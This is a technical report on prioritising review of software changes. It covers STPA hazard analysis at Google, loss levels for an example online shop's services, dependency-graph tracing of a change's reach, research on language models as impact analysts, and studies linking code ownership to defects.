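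With the diagram in front of them, the analysts take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA allows four kinds of *unsafe control action*:

- The controller doesn't act when it should. A customer returns a coat and payments sends no refund.
- It takes a wrong or inadequate action, such as refunding €5 instead of €50.
- It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, for instance by refunding the coat before the warehouse has checked the parcel.
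- It stops too soon or goes on too long. Payments abandons a batch of refunds halfway, or keeps resending one that has already gone through.

Finally, they look for *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. Suppose the processor makes the refund but its confirmation is lost. Payments treats the refund as failed and sends it again, as its programmers intended, and the customer gets €100 back for a €50 coat.

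Google has used STPA since 2020, and its most detailed published case concerns a program for putting road closures on Google Maps. When the analysis began, the program existed only as a design document. It would receive a file of all current closures, compare it with the previous file and add any new closures to the map. Suppose a closure first appears in the second file and the attempt to add it fails. The third file also contains the closure, so it no longer counts as new and the program never tries to add it again. Google Maps then sends drivers down a closed road, although every component did what it was designed to do. This can happen because the designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map.

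In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein says that engineers found about three gaps in this design in the first hour and a half. Five engineers eventually spent about 27 hours in total and found seven flaws, after analysing only about a fifth of the control structure. The 27 hours included fixing the flaws, which took little time because it meant rewriting a document.

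The second case applies the method to an actual outage. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) describes a program that reduced the computing quota of any service that wasn't using all of it. (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping its services running.) In 2021, the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it scheduled a cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no one was told that a cut was pending, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect on schedule. Checking the formula for the new quota would not have prevented the outage, because the formula was working as designed.

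The USENIX article reports that STPA has found hundreds of such scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, with each analysis taking engineer-weeks. That is encouraging, but the report comes from people who promote the method, and it counts flaws found, not outages avoided. The slides by Klein and colleagues claim that STPA prevented the road-closure incident. That may be true, but ordinary testing might also have caught the problem before launch. None of these accounts compares STPA with a conventional design review of the same length or gives outage rates before and after its use.

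The method is also hard to spread. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop turned up, and that most attendees never tried STPA on their own system. Beginners need an expert's guidance, especially in deciding how much detail to leave out of the diagram. Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, says in the podcast that teams often say nothing when his colleagues ask what their system is for. Google still says it is "exploring" the accident model behind STPA.

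Google doesn't apply the method in full either. Snover describes MIT's approach as requiring a nuclear plant to deal with every scenario, which he thinks is unworkable for commercial software. Klein's group usually stops about a fifth of the way through, because by then it has found so much to fix. It also avoids estimating probabilities, which are hard to get right without many past cases. Instead, it ranks scenarios by the number of ways each could occur and, more importantly, by what it would cost to prevent them. The number of ways is a rough substitute for probability, and a scenario with only one cause, but a frequent one, would be ranked too low.

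At 27 hours each, the shop's 40 services would take 1,080 hours, more than three times the 320 hours for the quick grading. STPA doesn't produce a grade by itself, but the shop could grade each service by the worst loss that any unsafe action leads to. It makes sense to grade everything quickly first and keep the longer analysis for services whose grade is in doubt, particularly where money or personal data might be involved.

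### Four levels for the shop

The shop's managers settle on four *loss levels*. A service gets the level of the worst loss that its failure can cause:

- **Level 1:** no effect on customers.
- **Level 2:** customers get a worse service but can still buy.
- **Level 3:** sales stop.
- **Level 4:** a loss that rollback, meaning a return to the previous version, cannot undo.

The numbers run the opposite way from most service tiers, where 1 is the most critical.

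The shop reserves level 4 for harm that remains after rollback and that someone has to repair case by case, if it can be repaired at all: wrong charges, exposed personal data, destroyed records and injury. Lost sales stay at level 3 because, although rollback doesn't recover them, they stop mounting once the old version is running again. The USENIX article makes a similar distinction. Google gives many services an *error budget*, an amount of failure that it will tolerate in exchange for releasing new features quickly. The budget for privacy breaches and data loss is zero, because fixing them quickly is not good enough.

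| Service | Worst credible loss | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Wrong charges, lost payment records | 4 |
| Accounts | Leaked addresses, hijacked or deleted accounts | 4 |
| Checkout | Nobody can place an order | 3 |
| Storefront | Nobody can see the products | 3 |
| Search | Customers have to browse by category | 2 |
| Email | Confirmations arrive late, twice or never | 2 |
| Internal dashboard | Staff see wrong totals or none | 1 |

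The two ratings of 4 are the easiest to defend because the harm can't be fully undone. The shop can refund an overcharge, but it can't reverse a rent payment that bounced because of it. Once a stranger has read a customer's address, fixing the accounts service does not make the address private again.

Checkout gets a 3 because payments checks every total against the price list and the amount the customer agreed to, and refuses the order if they differ. This score is more debatable, since a wrong total might seem as dangerous as a fault in payments, but the check stops the sale. Checkout would become a 4 if the shop removed the check, which does the same job as the clamp on the infusion pump's line, or if checkout started selling bundles and payments accepted their discounts unchecked. Checkout also never receives a home address, only a reference number that accounts can look up.

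The storefront is rated level 3 because it shows everyone the same pages, while the accounts service handles personal pages. If the storefront began showing customers their past orders, a fault could show one customer's orders to another, which would be a level 4 loss.

Search could be a 2 or a 3, depending on how people shop. Suppose a fault broke it for a whole day last year and orders fell by a fifth. Most customers evidently found their products another way, so search would be a 2. It would be a 3 in a shop where nearly every sale began with a search.

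Email is a 2 because the shop limits what its messages contain. Without those limits it could be a 4, since a sent message can't be recalled. A confirmation contains an order number and a link that works only after the customer logs in, and the accounts service sends password resets itself. Sending a thousand confirmations to the wrong people would embarrass the shop but disclose nothing sensitive. The dashboard is a 1 because it receives only daily totals, which staff use for information.

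Level 3 also depends on rollback working, which isn't guaranteed. Klein and colleagues give an example in which a new version no longer needs an older service, so engineers shut that service down. The new version then turns out to have a bug, and the previous version can't start without the old service. An outage that should have lasted minutes continues until someone rebuilds the service.

The teams that run the services shouldn't have the final say on these grades. Under GitLab's *Critical System Tiering Methodology*, a central risk team assigns each system's tier, and the system's owners only supply accurate information about it. At NASA, separate engineering and safety authorities resolve classification issues, with the agency's chief engineer as the last resort. A shop with 20 developers could use a simpler arrangement in which the head of finance, the manager of customer service and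 a senior engineer decide together. The finance and customer service heads would know things about loss that the developers don't.

### How the grades go wrong

Teams have an incentive to choose the level that benefits them. If a high level brings help at night and first place in the queue after an outage, every team will rate its service as critical. If it brings slower review, the same teams may rate their services too low. Overrating makes the scale useless for directing attention. Suppose the shop's 200 daily changes are spread evenly over its 40 services. With six services at level 4, careful half-hour reviews of their changes take 15 hours a day. With 30 services at level 4, the reviews take 75 hours a day and cover three-quarters of all changes.

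It is better to make a team that claims level 4 describe a particular event, including who loses what and why rollback wouldn't help, than to set a quota for each level, because some shops really do have many dangerous services. A payments team, for example, would have to write "we charge a customer twice and her rent payment bounces" rather than "Payments is essential to the business." The high water mark can also raise grades without anyone arguing for it. If all 40 services share one database that holds customer addresses, and each can read all of it, then each can leak the addresses and all of them are 4s. Those grades are correct. The problem is the shared database, and restricting what each service can read from it would lower most of the grades.

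Separate scales cause confusion too. GitLab's *Marketing Technology Tiering System* describes a points system for the marketing department's tools, with its own Tier 1 for "business critical" technology, so a reviewer who sees "Tier 1" has to know whose scale it is. Even a single scale can be used for too many purposes. GitLab's *DRAFT* proposal to change its security audits says that a system's tier had determined which controls auditors tested, including some that didn't apply to that system. The shop's levels measure how bad a loss could be, and the shop shouldn't also use them to decide salaries, budgets or which service gets a security audit.

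Most scales start from the organisation, so they can easily leave out harm to outsiders. Atlassian's definition of Tier 1 mentions customers and the bottom line, and the shop's own level 1 refers to customers. If a fault in payments skips the check for stolen cards, sales go up and no customer complains, but cardholders who have never heard of the shop lose money. Similarly, a leaked delivery address may belong to someone who was only receiving a present.

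FIPS 199 is better on this point because it counts harm to individuals whether or not they have any connection with the agency. *Categories of Harm and Impact Definitions*, from eLandings, a reporting system for Alaska's fisheries, is even plainer, grading distress and financial loss "to any party". The shop could adopt that phrase and interpret "customer" in its levels as anyone outside the company.

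The last failure is that nobody revisits the grades. GitLab's *Business Continuity Plan* assigns its risk team a "periodic" impact analysis, but the procedure in *Business Impact Analysis* covers new systems. A company that followed only the second document would grade each system once, when the system was new and the company knew least about how people would use it. GitLab has corrected old grades at least once. *Update Data Class + System Tiers from BIA Results* records a draft revision of both tiers and data classes after an analysis for its 2022 financial year.

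NASA's *SWE-021* requires the project manager to update the plans and start changing any supplier contracts to match if a system evolves into a higher or lower class. A class E prototype must move to the proper class once a programme agrees to use it in flight or on the ground.

In the shop, the internal dashboard is the service most likely to be missed, because a level 1 service gets so little attention. Suppose the purchasing team writes a small script that reads sales totals from the dashboard every night and orders stock from suppliers. An error in the totals could then commit the shop to buying 10,000 refrigerators, and reverting the dashboard's latest change would not cancel the order.

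## Tracing what a change can reach through dependencies

The dashboard became dangerous without anyone editing it, because a purchasing script had started to depend on it. A reviewer therefore needs to know the loss level of the service that a change modifies, which other components use the modified code, and how bad it would be if those components went wrong too.

Aircraft makers trace what a change can reach when they modify certified software, a process called *change impact analysis*. An organization that produces 200 changes a day needs a program to do it. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) gives a simple example. If a programmer changes the order in which a function sorts its results, any other function that relied on the old order may also need an edit.

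### Following dependencies backwards

Impact analysis usually starts from a *dependency graph*, which has an arrow from each component to every component it uses. If checkout uses payments, for example, an arrow runs from checkout to payments. Faults mostly spread in the opposite direction, from a component to those that use it. Checkout can't complete an order if payments breaks, but payments can still refund old orders while checkout is down.

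A program finds the reach of a change by working backwards along the arrows. The result is the *reverse dependency closure*:

1. Put the modified component on a list.
2. Find every component that directly uses something on the list, and add it unless it is already there.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The reach is every component on the final list except the modified one. The search adds each component at most once, so it ends even if two components use each other. A computer can search thousands of services in well under a second.

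Package managers, the programs that install libraries, already follow the same arrows forwards. The computer scientist Paolo Boldi explains that to build a program, they have to find its dependencies, the dependencies of those dependencies, and so on.

### The shop's graph

The shop's developers have written a small library called `money`, which adds up, rounds and prints amounts. The library and the seven services that the managers graded depend on each other like this:

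- Storefront uses search, checkout and accounts.
- Checkout uses payments, accounts, email and `money`.
- Payments uses accounts and `money`.
- The dashboard uses `money`.

Suppose an agent changes `money`. `checkout`, `payments` and `dashboard` use it directly, so they go on the list of affected services. `storefront` uses `checkout`, so the search adds it in the next round. Nothing uses `storefront` or `dashboard`, and the search ends with four services. A change to `accounts` reaches three services, and a change to `dashboard` reaches none.

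The shop then gives each change the highest loss level found among the modified service and the services it reaches.

| Change to | Services it reaches | Own level | Level of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `money` | Checkout, payments, dashboard, storefront | None | 4 |
| Accounts | Storefront, checkout, payments | 4 | 4 |
| Payments | Checkout, storefront | 4 | 4 |
| Checkout | Storefront | 3 | 3 |
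| Storefront | None | 3 | 3 |
| Email | Checkout, storefront | 2 | 3 |
| Search | Storefront | 2 | 3 |
| Dashboard | None | 1 | 1 |

For the library, level 4 looks right, since a rounding mistake in `money` could end in wrong charges.

Email gets a 3, which is too high. If email is down, checkout can still take the order and send the confirmation later. The closure treats "checkout uses email" like "checkout uses payments", although checkout can't sell anything without payments. Search is also rated too high, because customers can shop without it. If each service gets five changes a day, the two mistakes put ten changes a day at the wrong level.

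A shorter search wouldn't help. *Blast Radius* (2026) defines the reach of an edit as everything within *k* steps of it:

R_k(S₀) = { v ∈ V : d(S₀, v) ≤ k }

S₀ is the set of edited files or symbols, V is the set of all files or symbols in the repository, and d is the number of links between the edit and v. With *k* set to 1, a change to `money` no longer reaches `storefront`, but a change to `email` still reaches `checkout` and still gets a 3.

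The shop can instead record whether each link is essential or optional, and have the program ignore the optional ones. Email and search then return to level 2. But whether checkout can work without email may depend on how email fails. If email refuses the connection, checkout may record the error and continue. If email accepts the connection but never replies, checkout may wait, and after a few minutes so many orders may be waiting that sales stop. Developers can test both cases in a copy of the shop by switching email off and then making it hang. Until they have run both tests, level 3 is the safer estimate.

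### Where the links come from

Someone could map the dependencies among eight components by hand, but a program has to collect them for 40 services and hundreds of libraries that change every day.

A *static call graph* records which functions call which, based on reading the source code without running it. It can distinguish between functions in the same component. Suppose `money` has one function that rounds tax and another, used only by the dashboard, that shortens 1,250,000 to "1.25m". A change to the shortening function gets level 4 in a graph of whole components but level 1 in a graph of functions. A static call graph misses calls that a program determines only while it is running, for example when payments loads the module for a card processor named in a settings file.

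A *build graph* comes from the instructions for assembling each program, which list the files and libraries that go into it. *Continuous deployment for large monorepos* (Vestergaard and Munck, 2024) describes one Uber repository that holds the code of almost 3,000 Go services. After each change to the repository, Uber's system uses the graph in its build tool, Bazel, to work out which services' programs the change will alter. A build graph does not include network calls, however. The shop's storefront calls checkout over the network and includes none of its code, so the build graph would show a change to `money` reaching checkout, payments and the dashboard, but not storefront.

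*Runtime traces* fill that gap. A tracing tool gives each customer request a number and records every service that handles it. After a week of traffic, the shop would have a list of the calls that took place, whatever setting caused them. The list would omit any calls that nobody triggered that week, such as those for closing the year's accounts.

Version history is another source of evidence about dependencies, because it shows which files people tend to change together. If 17 of the last 20 changes to the order format also changed the program that prints delivery labels, the two are probably linked, even if no code connects them. Researchers call this *evolutionary coupling*. It is only a statistical hint. New code has no history, and a bulk edit that reformats every file makes unrelated files look connected.

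### How accurate the lists are

Researchers grade such methods by *precision*, the share of the listed items that the change affects, and *recall*, the share of the affected items that the method lists. If a change affects 10 functions, and a tool lists 20 functions of which 5 are right, its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.33 here.

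Stengg and colleagues tested how well static analysis finds the consequences of a change, using 263 bug fixes from 22 open-source Java projects. Evaluators sorted the edits in each fix into those that dealt with the bug itself, those that became necessary as a consequence, and unrelated ones, which they set aside. The static analysis started from the edits that dealt with the bug and had to find the edits that followed from them, by listing whatever called the corrected code or was called by it. On average, 15.8% of the items it listed were correct (precision), and it found 23.5% of the edits it was meant to find (recall).

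A shop could probably do better than this analysis, which followed links for only one step, ignored outside libraries and returned an empty list for any newly added function. The test also counted code as affected only if programmers had edited it, so it would miss a change to the rounding in `money` that makes invoices wrong without any edit to payments. Mistakes about single functions also matter less to a shop that only asks about services, since payments depends on `money` whether one or fifty of its functions call the library.

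People don't agree very well on these lists either. When three evaluators labelled the same 100 fixes, any two of them agreed, on average, on 51% of the consequences that either had named. Scoring one evaluator's list against another's would give an F1 of about 0.68, compared with 0.15 for the static analysis. The evaluators also had an easier task, because they only had to sort items they knew had changed.

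In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested which components a change actually breaks, which is closer to its consequence. They built synthetic systems of connected components and made changes that passed every test in the edited repository, then ran the other components to see which ones failed. Following dependency paths from the changed interface predicted the broken components with an F1 of 0.431. The predictions were wrong when components on a path tolerated the change, as checkout tolerates the loss of email, and when failures spread through links missing from the dependency graph.

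No test seems to have compared call graphs, build graphs, traces and version history on the same changes, so nobody can rank them with confidence. Stengg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Gethers and others combined version history, runtime analysis and text search on four open-source projects and got better results than with text search alone. Combining sources makes sense for the shop too, because missing a dependent does more harm than including a superfluous one. The shop could accept every link from the build graph and the traces, and have a person check the strongest pairs from the version history.

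### A few changes reach almost everything

Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* provides the best available data on how many services a code change can affect in a large company. Of 500,000 changes to the Go repository, 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. One such change is an upgrade to the library that almost every Go service uses to call other services.

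Vestergaard and Munck put the number of changes to this repository at more than 1,000 a day. At 1,000, about 14 a day would affect over 100 services, and three would affect over 1,000. If two people each spent an hour reviewing each of the 14, the reviews would take 28 hours of staff time a day, which is not much for a company with thousands of engineers. So a company that can compute how many services a change affects has enough staff time to read every far-reaching change closely. Uber also releases such changes to its least critical services first.

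Uber doesn't consider these changes more likely to be wrong than others, but a fault in one of them hits more services. A change with a small reach can still be dangerous. For example, the one-line edit that switches the bank amounts from cents to euros alters the program of only one service.

Reach is just as uneven inside individual projects. *Assay* (2026) measured the reach of modules (directories of code) in several open-source repositories. In Axum, a framework for building web services, the median module reaches 1.1% of the modules, but one at the 90th percentile reaches 91.1%. The gap is this large because nearly everything else in Axum uses a handful of hubs.

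The highest-level rule gives reviewers little information about changes to hubs, the components that many others depend on. If all 40 of the shop's services use one logging library, every change to that library reaches payments and gets level 4, even a corrected spelling in a log message. Similarly, Chianti, an older tool that Stengg and colleagues describe, found that changes to a program named Daikon could affect 52% of its unit tests on average.

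The shop can reduce false alarms without ignoring hubs. It can compare each service's assembled program before and after the change, much as Uber does, and drop the services whose program stays the same. An edited comment would then usually reach no services. The shop can also split the logging library, putting the wording of messages in one package and the code that could bring down a service in another. It will probably still have to read the remaining changes to the hub closely.

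The actual damage from changes is also concentrated in a few of them. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) looked at refactorings, which are rewrites that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, made by language models. Of the 106 that broke at least one caller, 69 broke five or fewer, but 17 broke between 21 and 50.

### Judging importance by position alone

A dependency graph takes little effort to produce, while setting loss levels takes up managers' time. It would be convenient if a component's position in the graph indicated how critical it is.

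*Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs* (Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2008) used the links among the binaries of Windows Server 2003, its separately compiled program files, to measure how central each one was. These measures identified 60% of the binaries that the Windows developers considered critical, twice as many as measures of code complexity did.

So a binary's position in the dependency graph gives some information about its importance that the complexity of its code does not. But the better measure missed four in ten critical binaries, and developers may call a binary critical partly because it often breaks, not only because its failure would be serious. The study's main purpose was to predict defects, which is a question of likelihood. In the shop, position alone would be misleading, because payments and email reach the same two services.

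The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a formula that ranks whole open-source projects. It comes from the programmer Rob Pike, and the Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score* applies it to ten signals about a project:

C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

Sᵢ is the project's value for a signal, αᵢ is the weight of that signal, and Tᵢ is a threshold above which a higher value earns nothing more. The logarithms keep very large values from swamping the rest. The working group publishes the values for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and the formula turns them into these contributions:

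| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Kubernetes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 87 | 0.934 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3,999 | 1.948 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.747 |
| Commits per week | 1 | 1,000 | 97.2 | 0.664 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 70 | 0.500 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,062 | 0.471 |
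| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,395 | 0.500 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.675 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 454,393 | 1.985 |
| Total | 8.5 | | | 8.424 |

Dividing 8.424 by 8.5 gives 0.991, the score that the working group reports. This is further from the top of the scale than it looks, because the negative weight allows scores above 1. The positive weights add up to 9.5, so by the published formula a project that met every threshold and had an update this month would score about 1.12. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* mistakenly divides by 9.5 instead of 8.5 when scoring a similar project, and gets 0.841 where the formula gives 0.941.

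Only the last signal, with a weight of 2, tries to measure dependents, by counting how often commit messages mention the project. Most of the others measure how busy the project is. A library would score about 0.34 if it had as many mentions as Kubernetes but was ten years old, had three contributors from one organisation, and had seen no activity of any kind for two years. Yet a mistake in it could do as much harm as one in a busier project, and perhaps more, because fewer people are there to notice it.

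The count also leaves out proprietary software that depends on a project, as OpenSSF (2022) acknowledges. After comparing the score with Census II, an inventory based on scans of companies' production applications, OpenSSF concluded that a general algorithm for criticality is far from straightforward. The score can help a foundation decide which projects to support, but it can't help a reviewer choose among changes within a project because they all receive the same score.

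### Links missing from the graph

False alarms from hubs waste time, but an untraced dependency is worse because it makes a dangerous change look harmless. Well-known outages have spread through untraced dependencies, and the shop has several such dependencies.

Some dependencies run through configuration. Suppose the payments code reads a settings file to determine whether the bank expects cents or euros. A call graph omits this dependency because no function calls the file, but an edit to the file can overcharge customers just as an edit to the code can.

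Programs can also depend on each other through a shared database. Suppose the accounts program stores each customer's country, and a monthly tax report reads that column directly. If accounts starts to store "DE" instead of "Germany", its own tests still pass, but the report leaves out every German sale. Messages between programs can cause similar failures. Suppose the checkout program sends a message for each order, and the warehouse program reads it to print the delivery label. If an agent renames the message's quantity field, the labels fail, and a search of checkout's code would not have found any reference to the warehouse program.

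Outside users are the hardest to find. The operator of a price-comparison site may scrape the storefront's pages every night without telling anyone. The purchasing script is inside the company but nearly as hard to find, and if it is missing from the graph, every change to the dashboard is still rated level 1.

*Assay* warns that even within one repository, an import graph leaves out code that a program loads at runtime and code that another program generates.

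Su and colleagues show that no method can fully predict failures through unrecorded links by making better use of an incomplete graph. Two shops could have identical graphs, and the same agent could make the same change to accounts in both. The tax report might keep working in one shop because it has a table of country codes, but fail in the other because it has no such table. A method that uses only the graph and the change must give the same answer for both shops, so it will be wrong about one of them. In tests on real libraries, adding details of how each dependent used the changed code helped a little, raising their model's F1 for predicting these failures from 0.142 to 0.198.

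The shop can find many of these links without understanding the programs, by checking what connects to each system. If every program has its own database login, an administrator can list which logins read which tables. The administrator can also list the messaging system's subscribers and see in the dashboard's access log that the purchasing team's machine makes the same request every night. For outside users, the shop can at best publish a stable interface and treat every change to it as far-reaching.

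Reviewers may also know about links that no tool has recorded, but it is unclear how often they mention them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on changes by agents and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in repository size. However, a reviewer who names distant code may only be suggesting that the agent reuse it. The shop would be unwise to rely on reviewers to think of the tax report unprompted.

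### Language models as impact analysts

A language model can read variable names, comments and bug reports, so it might recognise a link that a parser would miss, but the first tests were discouraging. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini 40 changes from Java projects and asked which other code would need an edit as a result. The median F1 was 0 for both models, so each model failed to name any correct item for at least half of the changes.

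The test was hard because the models had to read the code on GitHub through web searches, and an answer counted only if the full name matched exactly. When the researchers also supplied the text of the change, the median stayed at 0, but GPT-5's score at the 75th percentile rose from 0.22 to 0.40.

The same group's 2026 study combined the two approaches. Static analysis produced a first list of affected code, and a language model then removed and added items based on the bug report. In the best version, one AI agent gathered evidence about each item, another revised the list, and a third put it into the required format. Compared with static analysis alone, precision rose from 15.8% to 32.9% and recall from 23.5% to 33.8%, but the list still missed about two-thirds of the affected code.

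The researchers chose the models partly for their low cost, and the models couldn't look anything up in the repository. A stronger model that can search the code and run the tests might do much better, but inconsistency could still be a problem for a review policy. When the researchers gave each model the same 263 changes three times, GPT-5.4 Mini produced three identical lists for only 57 of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 262. With the less consistent model, an agent could resubmit the same change and get a different level.

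Su and colleagues trained a small model on the results of running changed systems. On synthetic systems it had not seen, the model predicted which components broke with an F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for following the dependency graph. The model was better for links missing from the graph but worse for links the graph contained, which is a reason to use both.

Their model can also produce probabilities. The researchers sample several predictions for the same change and count how many of them name a given component. If β is that share, it pays to adapt the component in advance when

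β > cost of adapting it / cost of leaving it broken

Suppose adapting payments costs €500 and leaving it broken could cost €5 million. The threshold for adapting it is then 1 in 10,000. With 20 samples, the smallest share above zero is 5%, so the shop would adapt payments whenever at least one sample included it and do nothing otherwise. The samples are far too coarse for the rare, expensive failures that matter most at level 4, so the shop would do better to check payments every time.

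Companies already sell similar tools. Qodo labels each proposed change as having a large, medium or small blast radius. It uses the term for a general estimate of risk that also accounts for the intent behind the change, so the label mixes consequence with likelihood. In its documentation, Qodo calls the feature a research preview and advises customers not to rely on it for business-critical work.

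Models have done far better when the system is described in words. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o could find which of a system's written requirements would be affected by a change to one of them. It found 85.7% of them, and a person had to check only 3.0% of all the requirements. With added background knowledge about the field, it found 95.8%, and a person had to check 3.4%. The study used only two sets of requirements, and tracing effects between sentences may be easier than tracing them through code. But the model also had a written account of what the system should do, which the shop doesn't have. A list of what reads each table and message would be a start, and the shop could add the same links to its graph.

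## What ownership records add

The shop's dependency graph shows that a change to `money` can affect payments, but it doesn't show which of the 20 developers understands how payments rounds tax. Most companies already have some record of this in their version history, which lists the author of every change. Some also keep a file listing who must approve changes to each folder.

Developers use *ownership* to mean two things. *Declared ownership* is a written rule, such as "the payments team approves changes to this folder". *Measured ownership* is a figure that a program calculates from the version history, such as "Alice made 60% of the changes to this folder". The two can differ completely, for instance if Alice moved to another team two years ago.

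### Who must approve a path

On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, teams declare ownership in a file called `CODEOWNERS`. Each line has a pattern of file paths, followed by the people or teams who own whatever matches it. The shop's file might look like this:

```
*             @shop/developers
/payments/    @shop/payments-team
/accounts/    @shop/accounts-team
/checkout/    @shop/checkout-team
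/dashboard/   @shop/dashboard-team
```

When someone proposes a change, GitHub compares each modified file with the patterns and asks the owners on the last matching line for a review. The shop can also require their approval, so that nobody can merge a change to payments until someone on the payments team approves it.

In *Automated Code Review Assignments*, Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025) looked for a CODEOWNERS file in the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found one in only 675. Of the 645 files they could parse, the median had two rules, and 244 had only a `*` rule, which gives every file in the repository the same owner and so can't help anyone decide which changes matter more. The more specific rules mostly covered build settings, documentation and licences.

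A declared owner doesn't necessarily review much or know the code. Lulla and colleagues found that designated owners took part in only a moderate share of the changes to their files and often hadn't written the code themselves. In the year after a project adopted `CODEOWNERS`, designated owners reviewed more per change than before, while people who had written at least 5% of a file's lines reviewed less. In some projects, adopting `CODEOWNERS` may therefore move reviews away from the people who know the code best.

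### Who wrote the code, and how often it fails

Suppose twelve developers have made 100 changes to `money`. Four made 20, 18, 16 and 14, and the other eight made 4 each. The usual measure of *ownership* is the largest contributor's share, which is 20% here. The four who made more than 5% of the changes are *major contributors*, and the other eight are *minor contributors*.

These definitions come from *Don't Touch My Code!*, in which Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) compared ownership with failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each binary (a compiled program file), they counted the contributors and the failures before and after release. Wilson (2011) reproduces their correlations in a review with the same title, and some of them appear below. A correlation near 1 means that binaries with higher values of a measure nearly always had more failures, and a negative correlation means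 that they tended to have fewer.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Largest contributor's share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The values in the last column are all low because many Windows 7 binaries had no reported failures yet. Larger binaries tend to have more contributors and more failures, but the link between minor contributors and failures remained after Bird and colleagues controlled for size and other known factors. They recommend reviewing changes by minor contributors more closely.

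In an earlier study, *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) calculated eight measures of the organisation around each of 3,404 Vista binaries. One was the number of engineers who had edited the binary and since left the company. Another was the number of organisations within the company that had each made more than 10% of the edits. For example, if three organisations made 200, 40 and 10 of a binary's 250 edits, this measure is two.

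A statistical model using only these measures identified the binaries prone to failure in the first six months after release. Its precision was 86.2% and its recall 84.0%. A model based on how much the code had changed had 78.6% precision and 79.9% recall, and one based on dependencies had 74.4% and 69.9%. The shop probably couldn't copy the method, since Nagappan and colleagues estimate that it needs about 30 engineers and three levels of management.

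Results outside Windows are less consistent. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) confirmed the link in four Microsoft products, including Office and Exchange. Files in which nobody had made at least half of the changes had about six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. The researchers left bug fixes out when they measured ownership, so the link does not come from counting outsiders who were brought in to fix existing bugs. Including bug fixes made little difference.

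*Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) examined seven open-source Java systems and found a strong correlation between ownership and faults in fewer than half of them at best. Code size explained much of the correlation. In one part of the Eclipse programming tool, the correlation between minor contributors and faults fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when the study controlled for size. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024), a replication at the company Brightsquid, found only a weak link between minor contributors and bugs in all nine projects, although code with a dominant owner tended to be better.

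Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Greiler and colleagues point out that Foucault's team kept the 5% threshold for single files, which have few contributors. In a file with ten changes, even one change is 10% of the total, so nobody can be a minor contributor. But Foucault's team also got mixed results for larger groups of files, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation. The development process probably matters too. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found the link in Windows Vista, Eclipse and Firefox, but its strength varied with the process used. An organization that wants to use these measures should first check them against its own past bugs.

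### Defects are not harm

All of these studies predict where software will fail without weighting failures by their consequences, so a fault that misdraws an icon counts as much as one that destroys a customer's files.

In the shop, measured ownership and loss level can give opposite priorities for review. Suppose two careful developers wrote nearly all of payments, while everyone in the company has edited the dashboard. Measured ownership would then direct reviewers to the dashboard, which has loss level 1, rather than to payments, which has level 4.

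| | Consequence | Likelihood | Who can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared ownership | A hint, if someone set a stricter rule for one path | Almost nothing | Who has the authority, though perhaps not the knowledge |
| Measured ownership | Nothing directly | Something, most clearly at Microsoft | Who has worked on the code, if they are still there and remember it |

Ownership records are most useful for the last column, because they help people choose a careful reviewer when a change's loss level is high enough to need one.

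### Signals the shop can use

A program can compare every change with the ownership records and look for warning signs, such as a change to code that belongs to several owners. If an agent edits payments, accounts and checkout together, a fault could affect all three, and probably no single reviewer understands all the code. Counting owners is a crude substitute for tracing what a change can affect, and it gives false alarms for harmless edits across many folders, such as spelling corrections.

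A path can also easily end up with no current owner, because everyone listed for it has left or moved on. Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects*, studied 80 large open-source projects and found that in most of the long-lived ones, over 80% of the submodules each had a single main author. When that author leaves, the next mistake becomes more likely. It may also last longer because nobody knows whom to call, which can increase its consequence.

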